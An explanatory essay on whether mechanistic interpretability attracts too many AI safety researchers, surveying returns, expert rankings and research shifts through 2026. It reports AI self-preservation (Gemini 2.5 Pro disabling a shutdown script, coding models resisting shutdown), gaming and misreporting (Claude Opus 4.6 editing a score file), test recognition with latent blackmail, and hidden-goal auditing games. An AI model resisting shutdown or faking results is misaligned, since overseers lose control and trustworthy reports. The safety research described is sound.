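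Commercial value weakens the argument for charitable grants in two ways. A company might have paid for the research anyway, in which case the grant achieved less than it seemed to, or the grant might have helped companies build the systems that the charity was worried about. Both arguments apply more to some projects than to others. A tool that stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases has plenty of potential buyers. Few customers would pay for a public test of whether sparse autoencoders miss dangerous features, especially if the result might embarrass the company selling the autoencoders, so a charity that funded one would be much less likely to duplicate what investors were already doing.

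## Whether the extra researchers would have done more good elsewhere

Mechanistic interpretability could attract a large share of newcomers and grants and still be the best use of them. To conclude that some of the newcomers should have gone elsewhere, a critic needs an argument along these lines:

1. Mechanistic interpretability has a large share of the people in technical AI safety.
2. Each additional person in a field achieves less than the one before.
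3. Most newcomers could work equally well in another area of safety.
4. At least one other area would gain more from an extra person.
5. So some of the newcomers should work there instead.

The published counts support the claim about the field's share, at least for newcomers. The rest of the argument is about what research achieves, which is much harder to establish.

### What one more person adds

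Returns might diminish because researchers tend to do the easiest work first. Segerie wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that researchers had studied induction heads because they were easy. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people in a young field favour projects where they expect to make progress. If they're right, researchers who join later face harder problems.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the total value of n people's work in a field is

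V(n) = a ln(n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how promising the field is. Each doubling of the field then adds the same amount, so growing from 100 people to 200 is worth no more than growing from 25 to 50. One more person adds approximately a/n.

If 200 people work in interpretability and 50 in another area, such as AI control, the last column of the table shows how many times more productive a newcomer would have to be in interpretability to justify choosing it. The value of a in the other area is 1,000 throughout.

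| Value of a in interpretability | Next person adds in interpretability | Next person adds in the other area | Productivity needed to justify interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | More than 4 times |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | More than 2 times |
| 4,000 | 20 | 20 | More than 1 time |

If the two areas are equally promising, the next person adds four times as much in the smaller one. If interpretability is twice as promising, the next person adds only twice as much in the smaller area, and if it is four times as promising, the advantage disappears. Nobody has measured how promising any area of AI safety is. Two people who agree on every headcount can therefore give a newcomer opposite advice if one thinks interpretability is five times as promising and the other thinks the two areas are equally promising.

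The headcounts are uncertain too. Arb Research's estimates of 100 to 200 people for reverse engineering and 5 to 50 for AI control would put the threshold anywhere between 2 and 40, even if the two areas were equally promising.

The advantage of moving also shrinks as people move, so advice to join a smaller field can be right for the first few people who follow it and wrong for later ones. If 30 of the 200 interpretability researchers switched, the areas would have 170 and 80 people, and the threshold would fall from 4 to about 2.1. If the two areas were equally promising, nobody else would have a reason to switch after 75 moves, when each area would have 125 people. If interpretability were twice as promising, that point would come after about 33 moves.

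The two areas are separate in the model, but work in one can help the other. Nanda suggested using a linear probe, which takes little compute, to pick out the most suspicious 1 per cent of an AI model's activity, then having a language model, which takes far more, check only that part. This would cut the compute needed for monitoring by a factor of about 100. Someone who improved the probe would be doing interpretability, but much of the benefit would go to AI control. The model also leaves out the time lost in switching, though a person who spends a year learning a new subject loses most of a year's research.

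With increasing returns, the advice would reverse, and newcomers should join the larger field. If the total value of a field were bn², where b is a constant, the next person would add b(2n + 1), which is 401b in the field of 200 and 101b in the field of 50. No field can have increasing returns forever, but a small one might for a while. Ten people may have to write their own software and teaching materials before they get far with the research, and they may have nobody to check their results.

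One of Nanda's own projects could support either view. He supervised a paper on how tiny neural networks perform a mathematical task called group composition. A second paper found that the first had missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both. Nanda thinks the third is right but isn't certain. The later researchers were clearly useful, since without them people would have kept believing a faulty explanation. But three papers are a lot of work to explain a toy network, especially when the explanation may still be wrong.

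A field's promise can also change as it grows. Nanda said there was much more to do in interpretability than a few years earlier, and that it was clearer which projects would be useful. For example, a newcomer could take a freely available model that behaves badly and use interpretability to find out why. If the amount of useful work doubled along with the number of researchers, the next person would add as much as before.

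### What the field has achieved

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that interpretability has had plenty of time and money and has almost nothing to show for it. Under the heading "High Investment, No Returns", they go through five methods that caused excitement and then disappointed people.

The oldest, feature visualisation, dates from 2015 and produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps did worse. A 2020 paper found that one such method gave almost the same maps after researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps can't have reflected much of what the network had learned. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern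 vanished in another set of sentences. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were responsible for one task. The parts they found worked less well when the team slightly changed the task's format. The last method on the list is the sparse autoencoder, which Google DeepMind had made a lower priority two months before the essay.

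Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They want the field to have fewer resources and AI safety planners to assume that it won't succeed, although they would let some exploration continue.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the field's central aim may be impossible. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Any short explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They think AI researchers should start with larger patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. This is a serious objection to ambitious reverse engineering, but a much weaker one to a linear probe, which has to detect only one concept.

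The list of failures is less convincing as a verdict on the whole field. Hendrycks and Hiscott chose the examples to show a pattern of disappointment, so the list doesn't show how often interpretability research succeeds. It also includes saliency maps, and Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from that approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention millions of dollars and more than a decade of effort, but they don't give a total or compare it with what other safety research cost and achieved. Even a complete record would only give the field's average return, and an additional researcher could contribute more or less than that.

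They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. Steering is part of this approach, and it also meets Barez and colleagues' definition of mechanistic interpretability. Someone who took the essay's advice might therefore move from circuits to steering and still count as an interpretability researcher, which would leave the number of people in the field unchanged.

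Anthropic's auditing game, in which most teams found a model's secret goal, is hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability research had no returns. Sam Marks and his colleagues let only some of the teams use a sparse autoencoder, and compared how quickly the teams found the goal. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with the autoencoder won. He said its New York member finished before its Pacific coast members had started work, so those members formed a separate team, which did less well.

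Safety researchers want interpretability for tasks like finding a model's hidden goal, and a team with an interpretability tool did this quickly. But the race is weak evidence about how much the tool helped. The New York researcher and the Pacific coast team had the same tool and got different results, so skill or luck may have mattered as much as the autoencoder. Researchers had also planted the goal. And because the tool already existed, its success doesn't show how much another researcher would have added to the field.

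Nanda's other favourite success is a chess study by Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues. They looked for problems that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters couldn't, and used a course to teach the grandmasters, who included former world champions, one of the program's concepts. Segerie had used an earlier study of AlphaZero to argue that people couldn't learn new chess strategies by looking inside the program. Schut and Kim's study is a good counterexample. However, Nanda knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, and he said this one had been a lot of trouble.

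An interpretability success counts for more if other methods couldn't have achieved it. In their review, Barez and colleagues ask whether researchers could do the same safety tasks equally well by other means. Segerie predicted in 2023 that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a model, it would probably have done so through ordinary prompting. Nanda's investigation of a model that seemed to be preserving itself went much as Segerie might have expected. His interpretability team started by reading the model's written reasoning and varying its prompts. They assumed this wouldn't be enough, but it was, so they ended the project having done useful safety work without analysing the model's activations.

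Linear probes pass the test more easily because they take little compute to run. Nanda cited work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic that found probes work well on leading models, even for detecting requests for help with biological weapons. Probes are older than the field, and Nanda expected some listeners to refuse to call them interpretability. If those listeners are right, the field loses one of the best arguments for its usefulness.

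Replying to Segerie, Richard Ngo objected to judging the research by its foreseeable uses. He said that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before people knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from experiments, and that interpretability had both. Segerie answered that this "proves too much", since it could be used to defend almost any research. Ngo's argument is a good reason to keep people in the field when their work has no obvious application, but it is a poor guide to whether the field should have 50 people or 500.

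### Whether people can move

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety overestimate how easily a researcher can switch subjects without becoming less productive. He thought he would be much less effective in another area, even leaving aside what he had learned about interpretability. He likes getting quick results from experiments and finds its problems beautiful.

Wiblin wasn't sure that people of 19 or 20 really differ so much in which research suits them. Trained in economics, he could imagine someone being good at microeconomics and bad at macroeconomics, but he couldn't see why a person would be an excellent fit for interpretability and a poor one for AI control. Nanda admitted that he had no data from randomised trials, but he thought the best junior researchers were far better than the merely good ones, and that it was often unclear whether their excellence would transfer.

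Nanda thought that whether researchers could do well in another area depended on what made them good. A driven and flexible person could probably succeed in most areas. Another might be a superb experimenter, a skill that people in AI control had told him they also valued. Those motivated mainly by interpretability itself might make themselves do ordinary machine learning, but with much less enthusiasm. By this account, plenty of newcomers could move from interpretability to AI control, even if Nanda himself couldn't.

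A few exceptions can change the answer for a whole group. Suppose that, of ten newcomers, nine would each do one unit of work in any area, while the tenth would do 20 units in interpretability or three elsewhere. If each unit is worth twice as much elsewhere, nine of the ten would do more good elsewhere. But the group as a whole would do more good in interpretability, where its work would be worth 29 interpretability units, compared with 24 elsewhere.

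| Who moves | Value in interpretability | Value in the other area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| All ten | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the nine | 20 | 18 | 38 |

Moving everyone is worse than moving nobody, and moving only the nine is best. This is close to Nanda's advice that people without a strong preference should choose a less crowded area. But newcomers may not know which group they are in. Nanda thought people were very bad at judging their own fit. He recommended trying several areas, because it was easy to learn only about interpretability, decide it was amazing and never consider anything else.

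Segerie had fewer doubts that researchers could be useful in other fields, since he expected most of the people drawn to interpretability to do more good elsewhere. To argue for technical work on AI governance, he quoted Ngo's career advice that a person with no background could plausibly write something that advanced the subject within six months. If that's right, switching to governance would take little time. But Segerie also suggested technical outreach, and claimed that two YouTubers had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. Even if they had, few people who are good at analysing activations would be equally good at making popular videos.

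Some people do switch out of interpretability. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda supervised at MATS, now works full time on AI control at Redwood Research, and Nanda was pleased about it. Nanda also said he sometimes advises people who aren't especially suited to interpretability to take opportunities outside it.

Data on larger groups of researchers are hard to find. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Many of those who planned to continue in research were interested in mechanistic interpretability. One alumnus was about to join an Anthropic team working on model organisms, another worked on AI policy in the US government, and a third was considering a move into governance because that field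 lacked technical knowledge.

These examples show that research training doesn't commit people to one subject. But MATS didn't report how many alumni had changed subject, so the survey can't show whether people entered through interpretability and then left it, as Segerie hoped. The 54 per cent who didn't reply may also have been more likely than those who did to leave the field altogether.

Another obstacle to moving is the limited number of places. The a/n in the model is what an additional researcher contributes, but an additional applicant may contribute far less. If an AI control group can supervise only two people, a strong newcomer who would do 20 units of work there takes the place of someone who would have done 18. The group gains two units, and the rejected applicant has to find other work. Nanda worried about a related case, in which someone who would be good at interpretability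 but falls just short of the standard for AI control applies only to control and ends up with neither.

A small field that is short of supervisors needs experienced researchers more than beginners. Segerie thought the opportunity cost of interpretability could be huge for researchers at the big companies, who are often experienced enough to supervise others. But they also have the most specialised knowledge to lose by moving, and Nanda's view of his own abilities suggests that some would be much less productive afterwards. Beginners would lose less by switching, but a small field may have no one to train them.

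MATS alumni have created some positions by founding organisations. One told MATS that Apollo Research, which now tests models for dangerous behaviour, wouldn't exist without the programme, and others founded Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. An organisation founded by a former trainee may later employ dozens of people, so it is misleading to count only the research the trainee would have done alone.

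### How specialists rank interpretability

Two surveys asked specialists to compare interpretability with other safety research, and their results seem at first to disagree. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported answers from about 125 alignment researchers surveyed by their company, AE Studio. Respondents rated broad research directions on a five-point scale from very unpromising to very promising. They rated interpretability and evaluations most promising, followed by work such as eliminating deception and editing models, then plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and finally theory.

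The respondents weren't a random sample. According to the longer version, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more, though 18 per cent helped to lead an organisation. The respondents also predicted one another's rankings accurately, so they knew which subjects were popular, and some may have adopted the popular view without much thought.

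AE Studio warned against concluding that all theorists should switch to mechanistic interpretability. Its staff suspected that people liked interpretability and evaluations because progress in them was quick, measurable and prestigious. AE Studio wants to pursue neglected approaches itself, so it had a reason to play down the ranking. But the respondents also doubted that existing research covered enough of the plausible approaches. A researcher can think interpretability is the most promising direction and still want the next newcomer to try something else.

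The other survey came closer to asking about an extra researcher. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, the experts rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. That sum would pay for about 25 people at $200,000 a year each.

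O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the 76 areas that had enough replies:

| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Product | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
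| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| Model organisms | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |

Applied interpretability did well, but the study of features and circuits did badly. This difference helps explain the apparent conflict with AE Studio's survey, which used much broader categories. Someone excited about interpretability in 2024 may have been thinking of probes, circuits or both.

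The ranking gives little support for moving people from applied interpretability to AI control or model organisms, the newer areas that Nanda mentioned. Applied interpretability ranked slightly above both, though its lead over control is too small to mean anything. If one of the four people who rated control's importance had given it one more point, control would have scored 18.06 and moved ahead. The experts were more enthusiastic about tests for deception and the monitoring of AI agents, so those are reasonable places to start looking for a better use of an extra researcher.

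The low score for feature and circuit analysis also hides a sharp disagreement. It had the second-highest variance of all the areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked. Because each importance rating was a whole number from 1 to 5, the published average and variance leave only two possible sets of answers from the seven experts:

- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1
- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1

Most of the seven experts agreed that the area was important, but two or three sceptics pulled the average down. The experts had chosen which subjects to rate and were supposed to know them, so the sceptics probably understood the research. Opinion on applied interpretability was much closer to unanimous.

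The ranking is an imperfect measure of marginal value, because only the tractability statement was about additional money. The importance statement was about completely solving an area's main problems, which one more researcher is very unlikely to do. So an area can rank highly because its problems are very important, even if it already has all the people it can use.

The two-year limit also puts slow research at a disadvantage. Three experts gave the highest possible importance rating to understanding how language models reason and where that reasoning fails, but its average tractability rating was only 3.5. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that such deep understanding probably needs a larger programme lasting several years. If they're right, a large increase in funding might achieve a great deal even if a small one achieved almost nothing, as in the model with increasing returns.

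The experts also did not favour an area just because few safety researchers worked on it. In the discussion of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, one commenter argued that mathematical theories of why deep learning works were neglected compared with interpretability. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked four such areas 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. Only three people rated each area, so they may deserve higher ranks. But a newcomer who chose the least crowded area without asking how promising it was could easily end up in one less useful than interpretability.

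## How researchers and funders changed their plans

Researchers who cut back on interpretability between 2023 and 2026 mostly blamed disappointing results. Those who allocate training places and grants more often cited the number of researchers or funders already in the field. Anthropic, the field's largest backer among the AI companies, expanded its interpretability work.

### Arrivals and departures in 2023

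Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability by August 2023, when Segerie wrote his essay, and Redwood went on to specialise in AI control. These moves have more than one possible explanation. Redwood may have decided that other people would now do the work, or that the work wasn't paying off. But Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were building new teams, so the results didn't look hopeless to everyone.

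One participant in the published conversation about the field's usefulness gave a reason for pessimism that would be a reason to leave even if the field weren't crowded. The participant thought that bottom-up interpretability would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful at all, that it was a long way from achieving them, and that most of the people working on it didn't seem to be on a straightforward path there.

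Some of the new teams also changed direction. By 2025 McAleese classed Apollo as an evaluation organisation, though its researchers still tested linear probes for detecting deception. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and a large part of the field put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. *The Story So Far*, a history of the subject on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes researchers as being in high spirits in this period, when they had begun using smaller AI models to label features automatically. By 2024–25, according to the same history, people were confused and miserable again.

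### How sparse autoencoders lost to a simpler tool

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers couldn't check directly whether a sparse autoencoder had found them. They usually judged it by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activations. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked with Nanda at Google DeepMind, published the results of a more practical test. They asked whether a sparse autoencoder could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks it hadn't encountered before.

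The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few of the sparse autoencoder's components to do well on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe can use every number in a layer's activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If most of the harmful examples ended in a bracket, for instance, a probe could learn to detect brackets. A classifier that uses only a few components has fewer ways to make such mistakes. If those components represented concepts like violence or danger, it should have kept working when the wording changed.

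The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also wrapped harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming vocabulary. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for a first check. The real test was a further 3,850 examples, from different collections and with different disguises:

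| | Used in training | Kept for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The "AIM" prompt, two role-plays and a computer-generated string of characters | The "evil confidant" prompt and one by a jailbreaker called Pliny |
| Harmless tasks containing harmful text | Count the words; ignore one numbered item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; suggest synonyms for its key words |

The model was a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and the classifiers used activations from its layer 20. Smith and colleagues scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

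The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the first check and about 0.999 on the final test. The best single component of a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 components fit it and also worked on new examples similar to the training data, but did distinctly worse on the final test. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

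In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. Performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar material and by 0.048 on the final test, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. If these figures use the same scale as the main results, a fall from 0.999 to about 0.951 means the probe would wrongly rank one pair of requests in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered for recognising harmful intent when it was disguised in new ways.

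Sparse autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and a component that responded to question marks exposed this. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental clues before the main comparison, which they acknowledged was slightly unfair to the sparse autoencoders because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose the same kinds of flaw.

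The experiment covered one concept in one model, and Smith and colleagues weren't sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should have won, because harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. They said the result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but other groups had recently reported failures in steering models and in removing dangerous knowledge from them, and Apollo had found linear probes better at detecting deception. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how Kantamneni and colleagues' promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative method. They had "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative findings more convincing.

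Nanda's team therefore gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It planned instead to compare different versions of a model, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason in writing before answering. It kept sparse autoencoders as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said it might return to researching them if someone solved their main problems.

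Smith and colleagues also speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs" (sparse autoencoders). They based this on the method's disappointing results rather than on crowding itself. They thought the large investment had made most sense while SAEs might have transformed the rest of interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, the same number of researchers looked too high. Their claim was about one method, and they responded by moving to other interpretability projects.

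Later evidence supported the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported tests on artificial data whose features were known in advance. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The artificial data may not closely resemble a real model's activations, but the result shows why reconstruction was a poor measure of progress. A research team could have improved it without getting much closer to the concepts it was looking for.

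### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a broader change. Nanda's team no longer aimed for near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now chose projects that might directly help to make powerful AI safe. Neither the team nor anyone else had made enough progress on the old aim. Sparse autoencoders still left a lot of each model's activity unexplained, and models' backup components made experiments hard to interpret. Meanwhile, newer models had started to behave in new ways, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks, so safety researchers had more to study directly.

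The team's main rule was to check progress on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. The team's favourite example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests was 0 per cent, but rose to about 8 per cent when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed the direction linked to recognising tests.

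The project fit Nanda's argument. Lindsey's team repaired the test with only a partial understanding of what was happening inside the model. They found the best direction by comparing the activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The 8 per cent figure should be read with caution, because suppressing the direction might have made the model misbehave for some other reason. Nanda's team thought this unlikely but said researchers should check for it.

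Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies without writing so first. In the auditing game, where teams tried to find a model's secret goal, they could search a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind's researchers considered the game excellent work, but thought some of the winning solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. They doubted that the same approach would succeed on a model whose developers hadn't planted the goal.

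Nanda's team wanted researchers to try simple methods first, as it had when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be preserving itself. The model had disabled a script that would have shut it down, but it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the work. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so confusion about the instructions doesn't explain every such case.

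The team recommended that researchers doing curiosity-driven work stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, to look for an objective test of what they had found. They could then continue, but only if they consciously decided to.

### Changing the problems instead of the people

The team also chose projects by comparative advantage, meaning what interpretability researchers could do better than others in safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, Nanda said his team started with everything that might help make advanced AI go well, kept only the work it thought essential, and then chose the projects that suited interpretability researchers. They know how to manipulate activations and how to investigate a strange behaviour for weeks while testing competing explanations. These skills are useful for auditing models or checking another team's safety method.

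This partly addressed the problem of moving people between fields. Someone who switches from mapping circuits in small models to investigating why a large one cheats can use much of the same training. That makes the switch easier than changing fields, and the new problem may have far fewer people working on it.

The team also widened its scope from research that both used a model's internals and aimed to explain its behaviour to research that did either. Suppressing a model's recognition that it was being tested now qualified because it used activations, even if researchers learned little about how the model worked. So did reading a model's reasoning, since this explained behaviour. The team readily said that much of this work wasn't mechanistic interpretability.

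In a companion piece published that month, Google DeepMind listed the work it thought most useful and singled out models that reason in writing as an "extremely neglected" subject. Most interpretability methods were designed to study how a model produces one token. A model with 50 layers can carry out about 100 sequential steps of computation to produce that token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each one can affect those that follow, so the sequence can be about 100,000 steps long. The choice of each token is also partly random, which makes it difficult to trace causes backwards.

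One way round this is to treat each sentence of the reasoning as a unit, which doesn't require a full account of the model's computation. Suppose a model writes "Wait, that can't be right" halfway through a maths problem. A researcher can have the model finish the problem 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the model gets the right answer 40 times in the first set and 80 times in the second, the sentence probably mattered a lot. The researcher can then use activation patching or other methods to study the point where the model produced it.

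The companion piece said that interpretability researchers had only a limited advantage in AI control, mainly in building probes that take little compute and investigating suspicious actions flagged by a monitoring system, and it didn't recommend a general move into the field. It also suggested using a model's internals to influence what the model learns in training, and comparing a model before and after a safety technique is applied to find out what the technique changed. Most of the areas it recommended were ones where training in interpretability would give a researcher a head start.

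In its own list of objections, Google DeepMind's team asked whether ambitious reverse engineering was really overcrowded and found it "pretty hard to tell". The team thought that most people in the field weren't taking a pragmatic approach, and it expected curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value justified because researchers enjoy it. But it hadn't counted these researchers, and a lot of curiosity-driven work isn't reverse engineering. The team was more confident that the next interpretability researcher would do more good on safety-relevant tasks than on a complete explanation of a network. It was arguing for a different mix of interpretability projects rather than a smaller field, since it wanted people to join it in working on those tasks.

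### The defence of ambitious research

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), stressing that he wasn't speaking for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compared pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and a programmer can work for a long time under a false assumption, whereas a proper debugging tool shows what the program is actually doing. Gao also thought safety methods would be more likely to keep working after AI technology changes if researchers knew why they worked.

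He disputed that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and checking whether the behaviour survives. They can test an explanation of a feature by using it to predict the feature's activations, putting the predictions into the model and measuring how much its performance drops. He admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He took this to mean that there was plenty of room for measurable progress, though a sceptic could reasonably see it as a sign of how far the field still had to go.

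Gao's best evidence was a comparison between two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. His team had since explained tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is a big improvement, but his team achieved it by training new models with very few connections, whereas the earlier researchers had studied an existing model. His methods will be limited to networks that nobody uses unless they can be extended to existing models, which Gao guessed was possible.

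A commenter replying to Gao questioned whether anyone could ever fully understand a large model, since it contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind. The commenter also saw no reason for a separate name if the aim was only to get more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, but liked most of the projects Gao described and wanted them to continue.

Another reply made a stronger case for the ambitious approach. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects deception and keeps training a model until the probe stops reacting. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to do so in a way the probe can't detect. A signal becomes less trustworthy as developers rely on it more heavily. Deeper understanding might let them find and correct the cause of the deception instead. The commenter thought ambitious research could still succeed in time, but imagined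 about ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team also wanted its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly valued results within two to five.

Richard Ngo objected to the team's way of choosing projects for much the same reason he had objected to Segerie's essay. He doubted that people make fundamental discoveries by asking which work will have the most impact within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress comes from less sweeping improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo accepted that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the other safety work he had in mind.

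Ngo's position also weakens the argument from crowding. He considered only about two areas of AI safety "robustly good", mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents). He was unsure whether most other safety research did more good than harm. If he is right, sending a newcomer from interpretability to a less crowded area could easily make things worse. Shah thought the other work clearly reduced risk on average, and most people who want researchers to spread out must agree with him.

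*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that each of the two camps had noticed something important and missed something else. It agreed with the pragmatists that ideas need to be tested against real behaviour and data. One reader of Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different things. If the two companies keep publishing, that variety also makes an additional researcher less likely to duplicate somebody else's work.

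### Anthropic's bet and the work of 2026

Anthropic's position had been clear since 2025, when Amodei called for more effort on interpretability. Its approach also shows that the two camps overlap. Lindsey's team of five had done the audit that Nanda's team cited as exemplary pragmatic research, but Lindsey's team often began with an open question and no proxy task. In one project, the researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character was before they found a direction in the activations that corresponded to it. Nanda's team thought Lindsey's team could explore in this way because it had excellent judgement and was often among the first to study a new model, two advantages that most newcomers lack.

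In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns in Claude's activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At any point in a text, the lens lists words whose patterns are active, even if the model never writes them.

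Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarised the experiments for a wider audience. In one, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active partway through the computation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This suggests that several parts of the model were using the same piece of information.

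The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. Claude could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero, and it summarised texts worse than a much smaller model. The patterns made up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so a small part of that activity seemed to be responsible for much of the model's more complicated reasoning.

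Gurnee and colleagues also applied the method to safety. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it entered the false numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had always behaved well in a test that tempts models to blackmail someone, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Lindsey's team had reached a similar conclusion about other tests by steering the same model, so the result didn't depend entirely on the new method.

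That year's evidence gave unusually strong support to the argument that interpretability can find things that outputs alone don't reveal. However, the Jacobian lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic called it imperfect. In the score-file example, people could also have caught the cheating by looking at what the model did to the file. The blackmail result would be harder to get by reading outputs, because it depends on changing what happens inside the model.

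Nanda reviewed the research at Anthropic's invitation and repeated some of it on an openly available model. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he called the paper "fantastic" and found the evidence for its main claims compelling. He expected the method to have some practical use, such as suggesting explanations for odd behaviour during an audit, but also to have limits. His praise means more because he works for a competitor and had been openly disappointed by earlier methods. His assessment also fits his preference for partial but useful understanding.

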